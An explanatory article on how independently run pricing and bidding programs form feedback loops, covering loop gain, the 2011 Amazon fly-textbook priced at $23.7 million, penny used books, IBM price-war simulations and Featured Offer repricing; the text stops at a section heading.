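# Runaway feedback between independently operated pricing and bidding bots

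## How two automated pricing rules form a loop

Runaway feedback between pricing bots happens when two programs with different owners each set a price or bid in reaction to the other's, and the reactions compound. The price can rise far above what any customer would pay, fall to a cent, or cycle indefinitely. In the best-known example, two sellers' software priced a biology textbook at $23.7 million on Amazon in 2011. Related failures have occurred in search advertising and cryptocurrency trading. A single line of arithmetic in each program is enough to create the loop, and each line can make sense on its own.

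### What repricers and autobidders do

A repricer is software that changes a seller's prices automatically, usually in response to rivals' prices. Small sellers can rent one for a few dozen euros a month. Calzolari and Hanspach (2024), in *Pricing algorithms out of the box*, counted 185 repricers from 130 firms. They distinguish fixed-rule repricers, which follow instructions the seller has chosen, from self-learning ones, which try out prices and adjust to the results. They relied on vendors' descriptions, so it is uncertain how much the self-learning products really learn.

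Fixed rules are still by far the more common kind in online retail, and they are short. Calzolari and Hanspach reproduce one that sets the seller's price five euros above the cheapest competitor's, provided that price is at least cost plus five euros. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) copied the control panel of a commercial repricer for an online experiment and reduced it to four kinds of entry. The seller chooses a starting price, a rule for when it holds the Featured Offer, a rule for when it does not, and an instruction for when a result falls outside the permitted range. The Featured Offer, also known as the Buy Box, is the one seller's offer that Amazon's main purchase button selects. With only nine permitted prices, the four entries allow 67,068 distinct strategies.

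Amazon lists all sellers of an item on one product page and notifies each seller's software of the others' prices. ChannelX's *Amazon’s New Subscriptions API and What it Means for You* (2013) described this service when it was new. Amazon's current developer guide, *Price Adjustment Automation Workflows Guide*, says a notice goes out whenever any of the twenty lowest offers on the item changes, or when the Featured Offer's seller or price changes. According to Amazon's *Notification Type Values*, only sellers with an active offer on the item get these notices, and these are the same sellers whose software can respond with a new price. The repricer collects the notice, identifies the item, applies the seller's rule and submits a new price. If that price changes any of the twenty lowest offers, Amazon notifies the rival's software, which then runs its own rule.

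Pricing rules react to each other at widely different speeds. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) reports that, of the five largest online retailers of allergy medicines, two changed prices within the hour, one daily and two early on Sunday mornings. In a letter to Britain's competition authority, MacKay and Brown cited a vendor that charged $249 a month for reactions within 90 seconds and $79 for hourly repricing. On Amazon's British seller forum, Seller_LBNcwL9dKwXun complained of a price that swung by 5 to 10% several times a day. An Amazon employee replied that the company has no strict limit on price changes but monitors for abuse.

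An autobidder does a similar job in an auction: it changes a bid automatically to reach a goal such as a position, a budget or a return. The research survey *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024) describes advertisers who now submit a goal and constraints instead of a bid for each group of keywords. They might ask for the most clicks for a daily budget, or the most sales at no more than a stated average cost. According to Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids*, its autobidder then computes a separate bid for every auction from signals such as the searcher's device, location and time of day. In shopping ads, those signals include how the advertiser's product price compares with the prices of others in the same auction, according to Google's *About Smart Bidding*. A price set by a repricer can therefore be one of the signals an autobidder uses to compute its bid.

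An autobidder can react to a rival's bid without seeing it, because that bid can change the price its own advertiser pays. In a second-price auction, the next-highest bid determines what the winner pays. *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (Hansen, Li and Nie, 2026) models an autobidder as a single multiplier applied to the value of every product an advertiser promotes. Changing one advertiser's multiplier can reorder several products at once and change the prices other bidders face. When this moves the other bidders' costs off target, their autobidders adjust their own multipliers.

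Some bidding goals bring advertisers into more direct conflict. Google's *About Target impression share bidding* describes a strategy that lets an advertiser ask for the first ad slot in 100% of auctions, which two advertisers in the same auctions cannot both get. Google also once let an advertiser name a competitor's domain to appear above. Search Engine Land's *Google sunsetting two bidding strategies in June* reported the withdrawal of that option, and Shah (2020), in *Update on the move to Impression Share bid strategy*, announced the transfer of the last campaigns that used it.

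### Loop gain and the four outcomes

Suppose seller A's repricer sets its price at *a* times seller B's, and B's repricer sets its price at *b* times A's. If B starts at a price *P*, A moves to *aP*, and B then moves to *abP*. Each further round multiplies B's price by *ab*, so after *n* rounds B charges (*ab*)ⁿ × *P*. The product *ab* is the loop gain. The table shows B's price over successive rounds, starting at $20, under three pairs of rules.

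| A's rule | B's rule | Loop gain | After 1 round | After 10 | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% below B | 10% above A | 1.089 | $21.78 | $46.91 | $1,420 | $100,883 |
| 2% below B | 1% below A | 0.9702 | $19.40 | $14.78 | $4.41 | $0.97 |
| 20% below B | 25% above A | 1 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |

When the gain is above 1, the price grows exponentially. In the table's first pair, it doubles about every eight rounds even though A undercuts B every time. A's 1% discount offsets only a small part of B's 10% premium, and the remainder compounds.

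A gain below 1 sends the price towards zero, until it meets a floor or the smallest sum the marketplace accepts. This happens only when both rules are pure multiples of the rival's price. If one rule also adds a fixed sum, prices settle above zero. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How Pricing Automation is Impacting E-Commerce*, the management scholar Dana Popescu suggests that a seller with a weaker customer rating price a set percentage below its competitor, while the better-rated seller charges a fixed amount plus a percentage of the competitor's price. Suppose A charges 95% of B's price, and B charges $8 plus 60% of A's. Only one pair of prices satisfies both rules, about $17.67 for A and $18.60 for B. If B's price is raised to $100, A goes to $95 and B falls to $65, then A goes to $61.75 and B to $45.05. After ten rounds B is within 30 cents of $18.60. Popescu found that simple rules of this sort,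 with well-estimated parameters, helped the market reach equilibrium.

At a gain of exactly 1, the price stays wherever it is set. If B's owner types in $30 by mistake and then hands control back to the program, A moves to $24, B computes $30, and the error becomes the new price. Neither rule refers to cost or demand, so neither pulls the price back to $20. Simple price matching, with *a* and *b* both equal to 1, has the same property. This property probably explains part of what Hillenbrand and colleagues saw when 966 participants, in fixed pairs, designed rules that then competed over 50 periods. Average prices settled after roughly ten periods and stayed fairly stable, and the starting price seemed to matter most in where they ended up.

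Undercutting by a fixed amount creates a similar loop. If each program prices one cent below the other, the gain is still 1, but each round also lowers the price by two cents. A price that starts at $20 reaches $12 after 400 rounds, and nothing in the rules stops it from falling further.

The fourth outcome is the Edgeworth cycle, a repeating pattern in which rivals move their prices in small steps in one direction until one of them jumps back. For example, seller A's program goes $1 below B but returns to $20 whenever the result would be under $12, and seller B's program always goes $1 below A. A's prices run 20, 18, 16, 14, 12 and B's run 19, 17, 15, 13, 11. A's next price would be $10, so its program jumps to $20, B follows to $19, and the descent starts again. The jump is a reset, a repricer's move to a high price to end a round of undercutting. In an auction the pattern can be reversed,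 with bids that rise in small steps and then drop.

Many commercial repricers offer resets. One version of Hillenbrand and colleagues' experiment included a ready-made "cycler" among its options, and prices in that version were visibly more volatile. However, *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a study of e-commerce data, found that cycling was relatively rare, even among products with at least one seller who used a repricing tool.

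### Floors, ceilings and slow reactions

A price floor and a price ceiling are the lowest and highest prices a program is allowed to set. A limit on one program can stop both prices from moving. Suppose A has a floor of $12 in the table's collapsing pair. In the eighteenth round, A's rule produces $11.72, but the program posts $12 instead. B then posts $11.88, and neither price changes again. Because B now has the cheaper offer, A's floor protects B's margin but reduces A's sales. A ceiling works the same way in the growing pair. If B may not exceed $40, B stops at $40 and A at $39.60. A carelessly chosen ceiling of $5,000 would also stop both prices, but at a level nobody will pay.

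At a gain of 1, bounds limit how far a mistake can move the price but don't reverse it. Bounds can also help produce an Edgeworth cycle. In the example, A's floor triggers the reset and A's maximum sets how high the price jumps.

If both programs have a floor and a ceiling and prices come in whole cents, only finitely many pairs of prices are possible. Two fixed rules that take turns must therefore eventually stop changing prices or repeat a sequence, so prices cannot grow forever. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022), a theoretical paper on sellers who choose algorithms instead of prices, assumes for its main results that prices do not cycle, and allows cycles only in a simplified model with two prices.

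Sellers do not always set both a minimum and a maximum price. Amazon's free repricer requires only the minimum. Amazon says that without a maximum, the tool keeps the offer from going significantly above recent prices. That should stop a sudden jump but is presumably weaker against a slow climb, since recent prices climb too. Google's autobidder has a comparable setting that caps the bid for each click. Google's documentation also lists a maximum bid for the withdrawn strategy of outranking a named competitor.

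Slower reactions make a multiplicative loop take longer but don't change its direction. If both programs react in 90 seconds, a round takes three minutes, and the growing pair gets from $20 to $100,883 in five hours. If one of them reacts only on Sundays, the same climb takes nearly two years, however fast the other is, because the fast program has nothing new to react to in between. The collapsing pair and the cycle slow down in the same proportion, but in the cycle, the seller who resets to the high price loses sales until the slow rival follows. At a gain of 1, a delay only postpones when one seller's mistake reaches the other. Delay also gives a person time to notice the problem, which is some argument for the option in Amazon's guide to collect notices over five or ten minutes, though that is still a short time for someone to notice.

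Update speed can also affect ordinary price levels. Brown and MacKay found that, for the same medicines, the retailer with daily updates charged about 10% more than the fastest retailer, and those with weekly updates charged about 30% more. They attribute this to slower firms having less reason to cut prices when they know a faster rival will undercut them. In this case, prices settle at different levels instead of spiraling.

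### Why neither owner sees the loop

Seller A in the growing pair has a rule that sets its price 1% below B's. If A checks the records, it will see that B's price went up, A's followed, and A stayed 1% cheaper throughout, as the rule intended. B's records will also show its rule working correctly. Either seller can read both price histories, but a price rise caused by a rival's higher costs looks much like one caused by a program responding to the seller's own price, and few sellers would think to check which it is. Popescu notes that a seller with hundreds of thousands of items can hardly monitor prices at all.

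Testing the rule in advance would not help much either, because the loop gain depends on both rules and A chooses only its own. If A prices 1% below its rival, prices grow exponentially when the rival charges 10% more than A, collapse when the rival also undercuts, and stay constant when the rival's premium exactly cancels A's discount. Amazon's guide offers developers a preview that flags pricing problems before they submit a price, but it checks only one price at a time.

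Three tests distinguish this kind of failure from an ordinary pricing mistake: the programs have separate owners, each program reacts to the other's output, and nobody watches the pair. Ownership depends on who chose the rule and whose money is at stake, so two sellers who rent the same repricer still count as separate. Ad auctions are harder to classify because the platform's own software may compute bids for several separate advertisers. The second test excludes a program that posts a ruinous price on its own. A seller who checks its own prices once a week is not watching the pair unless it also tracks how the rival's program responds.

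Some recorded cases meet only part of this. Popescu describes sellers who learn that a competitor's software updates at six each morning. They keep their own price high overnight so that the competitor's program raises its price too, then drop theirs to just below it. The programs have separate owners and react to each other, but one owner is watching closely and profits from the loop.

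## The Amazon textbook priced at $23.7 million, 2011

In April 2011, a postdoc in Michael Eisen's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to buy the lab an extra copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 reference work by the developmental biologist Peter Lawrence. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, reports that Amazon offered 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91, plus $3.99 for shipping. A seller called profnath listed the cheaper new copy. Another seller, bordeebook, listed the other for $2,198,177.95, according to Solon (2011) in *Wired*.

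Eisen first suspected a graduate student's joke. But two sellers were asking over a million dollars, and both looked legitimate, with over 8,000 and over 125,000 ratings in the past year. The next day both prices were close to $2.8 million and within $5,000 of each other. By the end of that day bordeebook had raised its price to $3,536,675.57, which was 1.270589 times profnath's price, the same ratio as the day before.

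Eisen kept reloading the page until he had the full pattern. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Several hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Both programs kept to these ratios for the next week. The used copies had no visible effect, presumably because each program compared its new copy only with other new copies, and there was only one other.

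### Doubling every three days

The loop gain is 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684. Each round therefore raised both prices by almost 27%, and at one round a day they doubled every 2.9 days. The table applies the two rules to the prices that Eisen's postdoc found.

| Rounds | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.73 million | $2.20 million |
| 1 | $2.19 million | $2.79 million |
| 2 | $2.78 million | $3.54 million |
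| 5 | $5.68 million | $7.22 million |
| 8 | $11.59 million | $14.73 million |
| 10 | $18.65 million | $23.70 million |

Ten rounds bring bordeebook's price to $23,698,697. Eisen recorded a peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, and rounding in the two published ratios can account for the $41 difference. The dates also fit, since CNN's *Amazon seller lists book at $23,698,655.93* (2011) says he watched from 8 to 18 April. Now I Know's *The Making of a Million-Dollar Fly* puts the other copy at "$18 million and change" at the peak, which agrees with the calculation.

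Profnath's discount barely slowed the price increase. If profnath had matched bordeebook's price exactly, the doubling time would have been only half an hour shorter. Profnath would have had to undercut bordeebook by more than 21% to bring the gain below 1.

Nobody recorded how the climb began, but the same arithmetic gives a rough date. After the prices came down, bordeebook's program set a price of $134.97. A climb from that price under the same rules would have taken about 51 daily rounds to reach the peak, which puts the start in late February. The postdoc would then have found the page after about 41 rounds. This estimate assumes both the starting price and an unchanged rule. It depends only weakly on the starting price, since a climb from $40 would take 56 rounds and one from $1,000 would take 42. A change in how often the programs ran would matter more, and Eisen observed their timing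 only in April.

If the estimate is roughly right, neither seller corrected the listing for about seven weeks. Victor Rosenman, whose company Feedvisor sold repricing software to Amazon sellers, told CNN that a price ceiling would have prevented the episode and that leaving one out was "a very basic mistake". A $500 ceiling on bordeebook's program would have stopped the climb from $134.97 in the sixth round.

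Without a ceiling, there was little to stop the price from rising. Lawrence found the episode funny and said he had hoped the price would reach a billion dollars, which would have taken another 16 rounds. Amazon's systems might well have allowed it. More than two years earlier, according to Now I Know, Brian Klug had found a CD-ROM on Amazon for $2.9 billion and ordered it. Amazon canceled the order a few days later. The cause of that price is unknown.

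### Why bordeebook charged more than its rival

Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a tiny margin, as in Eisen's example of $9.98 against $10.00. Bordeebook's rule is harder to explain, because it kept the seller's price 27% above that of another new copy on the same page.

Eisen considered two reasons why bordeebook would set its price above the other seller's. Some buyers might pay extra for a seller with far more positive feedback, though he thought this was risky to rely on while the book sat unsold. He thought it more likely that bordeebook did not have the book. If it received an order, it would buy a copy from the other seller and resell it, so its price had to cover that seller's price and leave a profit.

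The bookseller Dan Gregory took the first reason more seriously. *The Genetics of Book Price Design* (Gregory, 2011) describes two shortcuts for sellers who know nothing about the books they sell. They can price just below an existing copy, or somewhat above it to suggest a better copy or a better class of bookseller. Gregory says the second method can work and some sellers rely on it. His own firm priced by hand, so he was describing what he had seen in the market. If he is right, a seller with the book in stock could also have chosen bordeebook's rule.

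Gregory adds that some sellers use both methods at once, perhaps listing the higher prices under a second name. Profnath and bordeebook could therefore have had the same owner. Eisen's record doesn't rule this out, but an owner would gain very little by undercutting their own price by 0.17%.

The multiplier gives some support to Eisen's guess. The figure 1.270589 equals 1.08 divided by 0.85, to about one part in a million. A reseller would arrive at it if it wanted to make 8% on its purchase price after paying Amazon's usual 15% commission on books. It would buy the book for $100, list it at $127.06, pay Amazon $19.06 and keep $108. The match could be a coincidence, and it doesn't directly show whether bordeebook had the book in stock. Still, a seller that already owned the book would have no obvious reason to treat a rival's price as its own cost.

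### Selling books the seller does not have

Booksellers call the practice Eisen suspected "bookjacking." The Independent Online Booksellers Association's definition, *bookjacking / bookjacker*, describes businesses that upload data about books, imply that they have copies ready to ship, and look for a copy only after a customer orders. They usually ask the real owner to send the book directly to the customer.

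*Bookjacking* (Langer, 2021) is an edited discussion of the practice among the association's members. Chris Volk of Bookfever.com estimated that fewer than 50 of the almost 12,000 sellers on the book marketplace AbeBooks worked this way, but that most of them listed millions of books each. A seller may list one title several times, in different conditions and at different prices. In one of her examples, the charity Goodwill had two hardcover copies of a book on Amazon at $32, while two sellers she took for bookjackers asked $84 and $88, much larger markups than Bordeebook's 27%.

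Volk also described how these listings depend on real copies. She once bought an uncommon local history, and within hours of its owner taking down his listing, every other copy she could see online disappeared. *Fraud in the Book Biz* (Stark, 2016) includes a letter in which she recalled ordering a large seller's two cheap copies of a reference book. The bookjackers' cheap listings disappeared too, and by the time she wrote, their prices were higher than that of the cheapest real copy still on sale. Their prices evidently followed whichever real copy was cheapest.

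Bordeebook partly fits this description. It had the very large number of ratings that Volk associates with such sellers, and its price followed the price of a copy that someone else presumably owned. But large conventional booksellers also collect ratings and use repricers, so Eisen's guess is plausible but unproven.

Not all booksellers object. Some told Langer that a bookjacker pays them their full asking price, and a reader of Anderson's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) pointed out that bookshops have long sold titles from wholesalers' catalogs without stocking them. Complaints tend to start with returns. Peter Dast of Bookworks unknowingly sold to a bookjacker, which then wanted a refund because the book was not what its own customer expected. Amazon permits some versions of the practice. Amazon's *The Drop Shipping Rulebook* allows a seller to buy from another seller and have the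 goods sent directly to the customer only if the buying seller is identified as the seller of record. A seller could meet that condition, which concerns whose name the customer sees, without owning the book when it lists it.

Listing a book without having it in stock gives a seller a sound reason to charge a multiple of someone else's price. This matters for runaway prices because undercutting alone can never bring the loop gain above 1. A reader of Language Log's *Book price puzzle* (2022) described two sellers without stock who each plan to buy from the other and add 10%. The gain is then 1.21, and the price doubles in fewer than four rounds.

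### How the climb ended

On 19 April, the day after the peak, profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Bordeebook's price soon dropped to $134.97, which is 1.27059 times as much. Bordeebook's rule produces that figure to the cent, so the second change needed no human decision.

The first change is harder to explain. Eisen wrote that "somebody ultimately noticed", and Anderson states as fact that profnath noticed and lowered the price. Both inferred this from the price. Someone at profnath most likely did lower it, since the seller's program had followed bordeebook's price upward every day that Eisen watched. But Amazon might have contacted the seller, or profnath might have reloaded its whole inventory for some other reason. Profnath's rule could also have produced the new price by itself if a third seller had briefly offered a new copy at about $106.41, though Eisen mentions no such copy.

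Lowering the price did not change the loop gain. If both rules had kept running once a day, bordeebook's price would have reached about $349 by 23 April. Anderson found the price at $237.19 on that date. Neither program would have produced that figure from the new starting prices, so either the rules or the sellers must have changed.

Also on 23 April, commenters in MetaFilter's *Your price is lifting mine higher* (2011) reported a price of almost $1,000 and only one remaining seller. One wondered whether somebody had bought the other copy. The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* reported that on 26 April bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy and profnath was no longer listed. Another bookseller was offering a copy in better condition for $197.67.

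Bordeebook's price of $956.98 was probably a default. A commenter on MetaFilter found the same price on an unrelated title in bordeebook's Amazon shop, which would be an unlikely coincidence if each price depended on a rival's. Once profnath's listing was gone, bordeebook's program may have had no other new copy whose price it could multiply, and used a preset figure instead. The climb had ended with profnath's price cut, but the feedback loop probably continued until its listing disappeared. Whether profnath sold the book or withdrew it is unknown.

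### Extreme book prices since 2011

Eisen thought it impossible that his lab had by chance found the only price spiral of this kind. Booksellers had at least heard of others. *Algorithmic book pricing and its implications*, a blog post from viaLibri, a search engine for old books, says prices have reached the millions when only two copies are for sale and each seller's program is set to be the second cheapest. The second cheapest of two copies is also the most expensive, so each program keeps raising its price above the other's. The post does not name a book.

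Eisen's case was convincing because it included a series of prices from both sellers. Few later reports have this evidence, and a single absurd price can have many causes. Morris (2020), in *What causes crazy-high prices on Wayfair and Amazon?*, found that small sellers sometimes set an outrageous price because it is quicker than taking down an out-of-stock item. Larger brands do it to hide a faulty listing. Low stock at a supplier can also push an automatic price up, and a retailer may price one item high to make another look reasonable.

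A single program can also set an extreme price without a competitor. According to viaLibri, a program with few or no other copies to compare may try a very optimistic price. A commenter on MetaFilter had bought the same book for $11 and then $9, and found the last remaining copy at $1,700. Over the following months it fell to $416. This looks like one program slowly lowering its price until somebody buys.

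The best-known later report, Streitfeld's *Amazon’s Curious Case of the $2,630.52 Used Paperback* (2018), begins with Deborah Macgillivray's romance novel *One Snowy Knight*. One seller offered it at $2,630.52 while other copies on Amazon cost as little as 99 cents, and the most expensive copy later rose to $2,800. A scholarly book on the novelist William T. Vollmann was listed at $3,204, more than 32 times the going price. Amazon told Streitfeld that the examples he had shown it were errors and that it had removed them, but it would not explain its policies on such prices.

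Most of Streitfeld's examples look like prices that somebody chose, rather than the result of a loop. A seller called Red Rhino asked about $600 for every book on the first few pages of its Amazon shop, including *Fahrenheit 451* and *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*. Another, Acme Books, charged exactly $691 for quite a few titles. A loop multiplies each book's starting price for as long as it runs, so it would leave unrelated books at very different prices. Peter Andrews, a former Amazon employee, suggested a motive: a seller who lists a $10 book at $610 needs only one buyer to make $600.

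That explanation depends on somebody buying the books. In viaLibri's *Thoughts on Amazon’s $2630.52 Bodice Ripper*, a reply to Streitfeld, the blogger blamed faulty repricing software and expected never to see evidence that such books sell. But Streitfeld found that Red Rhino held the Featured Offer for John Sladek's mystery *Invisible Green* at $664, although other sellers had copies for as little as $30.

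Duplicate product pages can shield high prices from cheaper offers. Streitfeld found used copies of Elisabeth Petry's *At Home Inside* at $1,900 to $2,464 on one page, while another page for the same book listed a single copy at $691. In Langer's discussion, the bookseller Jeremy Moberg-Sarver complained that sellers were creating huge numbers of these duplicates. He offered one CD for $19.98 on its original page, but shoppers who searched for it saw a duplicate's price of $898.87. A repricer that compares offers on only one page would miss the cheaper copy on the other.

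Several similar prices on one page are better evidence that programs were reacting to each other. The New York Times' *What Happened to Amazon's Bookstore?* reports that three sellers offered John Boland's thriller *Hominid*, list price $15, for $907, $930 and $987. At least two of them may have based their prices on a competitor's. Even so, the prices need not have spiraled, because two programs can follow a third seller's high price without raising it further.

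The strongest later candidate for a feedback loop appeared on Language Log in December 2022. The blog's author found a book listed at $33,634.25 on Amazon and $17.76 on AbeBooks. A reader noticed that Amazon had a second copy only 91 cents cheaper, which suggests that one seller's program was undercutting the other's. Another reader looked up the price history and found that the book had cost about $11 until November 2020, when it jumped to $850, and that it reached about $38,000 in July 2021.

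Either a loop like the one in 2011 or a mistake could have produced those peaks. One reader suggested that a seller had put a product code in the price column of a spreadsheet. If a competitor's repricer then undercut the mistaken price by 91 cents, the page would have looked the same. To tell the two apart, someone would have needed to record both sellers' prices while they rose, as Eisen did.

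## Used books at one cent and the undercutting wars between repricers

The textbook's price rose because one seller's rule kept its price above its rival's. A more common rule is to price just below the cheapest rival, and two programs that follow it start a price war. Researchers at IBM simulated such price wars before most online sellers had repricers.

### IBM's simulated price wars

*Dynamic pricing by software agents* (Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald, 2000) models a market in which five programs sell the same item, such as a particular book. A quarter of the buyers check one seller's price, a quarter compare two, and half compare all five. Buyers take the cheapest offer they have seen, provided it costs no more than the item is worth to them. That value is spread evenly across buyers from 0 to 1. The item costs nothing to produce, so a seller without competitors would charge 0.5. Each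 program holds its price for a short random interval and then recalculates it.

The researchers compared three pricing rules. The game-theoretic rule draws a random price from a distribution computed in advance, without using rivals' current prices. The "myoptimal" rule, short for myopically optimal, uses those prices to set the price that earns the most until a rival changes its price. The derivative-following rule uses no information about buyers or rivals. It keeps moving its price in one direction until profit falls, then reverses direction.

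Five myoptimal programs repeatedly undercut each other from 0.5 down to about 0.02. The cheapest seller reached 65% of buyers, while the most expensive reached only the 5% who happened to check only its price. The paper puts the cheapest seller's share at 80%, but its buyer mix and the price at which the cycle turned both imply 65%. At 0.0196, selling to the larger group earned no more than selling to the smaller one at 0.5, so one program jumped back to 0.5, the others moved just below it, and the descent started again. This pattern is an Edgeworth cycle, although no program had an instruction to reset its price.

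| Sellers in the market | Average profit per seller |
|---|---|
| Five game-theoretic programs | 0.0129 |
| Five myoptimal programs | 0.0337 |
| Five derivative-following programs | 0.0387 |
| A cartel charging 0.5 | 0.0500 |

Derivative followers used the least information and earned the most when all five sellers used them, but their high prices could not last if sellers were free to switch programs. A single myoptimal program among four derivative followers earned 0.0690, while the others dropped to 0.0225 each. Every remaining seller would then gain by switching too, until all five were in the price war and earning 0.0337 each.

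Kephart and colleagues also found that among myoptimal sellers the one that repriced fastest earned the most, and they expected an arms race in speed. The bookseller Books.com set its price only when a customer asked, after checking competitors such as Borders. The researchers foresaw that if Borders did the same, each request for a price would trigger another request to the other shop, and neither would ever produce a price.

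The researchers then tried Q-learning, in which a program learns from experience how much each price is likely to earn over time, including the effect on what its rival does next. When two such programs gave enough weight to future profit, they ended each price war almost as soon as it began. Prices never fell below 0.44, and the pair earned 97% of what a two-seller cartel could, compared with 71% for two myoptimal programs. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates the concept of algorithmic collusion to around 2015, some fifteen years after this result.

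### A sale at one cent

On Amazon, many undercutting wars over used books drove prices down to one cent, where they stayed. This was the lowest price a seller could set, according to a forum discussion titled *why is $.01 + $3.99 the modal price for used books*. A blog post, *a new competitor for readers dollars used books* (2015), quotes a New York Times article that found hundreds of thousands of books at this price. One was Jennifer Egan's *A Visit From the Goon Squad*, which won the 2011 Pulitzer Prize for fiction. Amazon itself sold new copies for $18.82 in hardcover and $9.19 in paperback.

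Book Riot explains that the large used-book companies told their software to offer the cheapest listing on Amazon, whatever the price, rather than choosing one cent themselves. When several companies give the same instruction and have plenty of copies, the only price that satisfies all of them is the lowest one the marketplace accepts.

Sellers could still make money on a one-cent book because the buyer also paid $3.99 for shipping. The table shows one sale, using Amazon's fees as Chen, Mislove and Wilson list them in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (2016). The $2.60 for postage, packing and labor is an assumption.

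| | Occasional seller | High-volume seller |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the book | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Shipping charge | $3.99 | $3.99 |
| Amazon's fee per item | −$0.99 | none, but $39.99 a month |
| Amazon's closing fee for books | −$1.35 | −$1.35 |
| Postage, packing and labor | −$2.60 | −$2.60 |
| Result | −$0.94 | $0.05 |

Amazon's 15% commission on one cent rounds to zero. The calculation also assumes that Amazon did not apply its minimum commission of a dollar or more, since that would have turned both results into losses. Occasional sellers would probably do worse than the table shows because they lack a cheap way to pack and post single books.

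A five-cent profit fits TeleRead's description of a few pennies per book. At that rate a company needs 800 sales a month to cover the subscription, so the business works only at high volume. Book Riot describes companies that take books charities have rejected, scan up to 60 a minute, and recycle most of them. TeleRead says penny books made up only about half of these companies' sales. The same book sold for $1 would leave a profit of 89 cents instead of five.

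The price collapse was smaller than it looked, because the buyer of a one-cent book still paid $4.00 and undercutting could not reduce the $3.99 shipping fee. That left an effective floor slightly above what the most efficient companies spent on a sale. New goods bought at wholesale have no such protection, as some Amazon sellers discovered in 2014 when their stock briefly went on sale for a penny. Repricers were also not the only reason used books were cheap. Copies of old bestsellers far outnumbered the people who wanted them, and sellers pricing by hand would probably have reached about the same price later.

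Penny books became rarer when some sellers found a way around the shipping charge. A former Amazon bookseller explains in *why are some books so cheap on amazon* that sellers could send their stock to Amazon's warehouses, which shipped it free to Prime members. A book listed at $3.99 then cost a Prime member one cent less than a penny book with shipping, and it arrived sooner. The bookseller thinks common books cost more now than they did in the penny sellers' day.

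### The contest for the Featured Offer

The best early count of repricers for new goods comes from Chen and colleagues. They recorded prices from up to 20 sellers, and sometimes more, for each of 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes, over about three months in 2014 and six weeks in 2015. They could not see the sellers' software, so they looked for sellers whose prices rose and fell with the lowest price, the second-lowest price or Amazon's own price. They also required at least 20 price changes on a product, to rule out coincidences.

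This method identified 543 sellers, who made up 2.4% of sellers in the data but 38% of those who had changed any price at least 20 times. Most followed the lowest or second-lowest price, and 176 followed Amazon's. These categories overlap. Of the sellers matching the lowest price, 70% stayed within a dollar of it. The count probably misses repricers that had little to react to, and it excludes used goods.

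Prices changed much more often on products that these few sellers offered. The Featured Offer price stayed the same throughout for 20% of products without a detected repricer, compared with 2% of products with one. Some prices changed hundreds of times. Sellers without detected repricers never changed the price on 65% of their listings. Chen and colleagues knew of the $23 million textbook but found no comparable case of runaway pricing in their data.

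Sellers have a reason to undercut by even a cent because a lower price can help them win the Featured Offer. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that 82% of Amazon's sales went through it, so the seller who holds it gets most of the customers. They trained a model to predict which seller Amazon would pick. Two measures of how far a seller's price was above the lowest accounted for 69% of the model's weight. Customer feedback and whether Amazon was the seller made up most of the rest.

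Price does not fully determine which seller wins, however. Guessing the cheapest seller was right only 50 to 60% of the time, while the full model reached 75 to 85% even on products with many sellers. Sellers with repricers often won without being cheapest, apparently because they had much more customer feedback. A well-rated seller can therefore match a rival's price where a newcomer would have to undercut it.

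Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, which uses data from a repricing company, shows that sellers have a strong incentive to undercut each other. If a rival cuts its price by 1%, a seller can expect to lose more than half of its sales through the Featured Offer. A one-cent cut costs almost nothing by comparison, and the rival has the same reason to respond with a cut of its own.

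Musolff found that when sellers turned on a repricer, their own prices fell by about 7% on the first day and eventually by almost 17%. The Featured Offer's price did not change on the first day, but it was about 5% lower after 15 days and eventually 9.67% lower. This delay suggests that the new programs first undercut existing prices and that competitors then responded. Before turning on the repricer, the sellers had held the Featured Offer 26% of the time. That share rose by 11 percentage points in the first 15 days, but the gain had shrunk to 9 points after two months.

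### What ends a round

If no seller resets its price, the sellers' price floors determine where the price stops. Suppose three sellers have floors of $12, $10 and $7, and each program goes one cent below the cheapest rival. The first stops at $12 and the second at $10. The third settles at $9.99, well above its own floor, because neither rival can undercut it. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a seller was willing to go as low as $12 but mostly charged prices up to 40% higher.

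Prices can rise again when a rival sells out. If the seller at $9.99 runs out of stock, no remaining competitor is below the $10 seller, whose program then raises its price to $11.99. The next buyer pays $2 more, though no one decided to raise prices. This rarely raised the price of penny books, because plenty of other copies were still listed at a cent after one sold.

A reset raises the price while all the sellers still have stock. Musolff compared the options in widely used repricers and found that all offered undercutting and most offered some kind of reset. Informed and Aura let a seller return to its maximum price when a competitor goes below the seller's minimum. Other resets run on a schedule. SellerSnap has a "Yo-Yo" rule, which in the company's example raises the price to the maximum for 20 minutes in every 180. Informed's "Smart Price Reset" picks the hours with the fewest past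 sales, "in order to help drive prices up".

Those hours are usually at night. Musolff shows a typical offer whose price jumps between 2 and 5 a.m. Chicago time, drops sharply when the day begins and then declines in small steps. A seller with a high price at 4 a.m. loses few customers, and its rivals' programs may have raised their prices too by the time the day begins.

Resets raised the Featured Offer's price gradually. In markets with two to five serious competitors, the resetting sellers' highest prices rose by about 13% almost immediately, but the Featured Offer's price did not change at first. It was about 3% higher after one month and 8% higher after three, and Musolff estimates an eventual increase of 11.4%. In more crowded markets, the effect on competitors was weaker and harder to detect.

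### Why a reset needs a rival that undercuts

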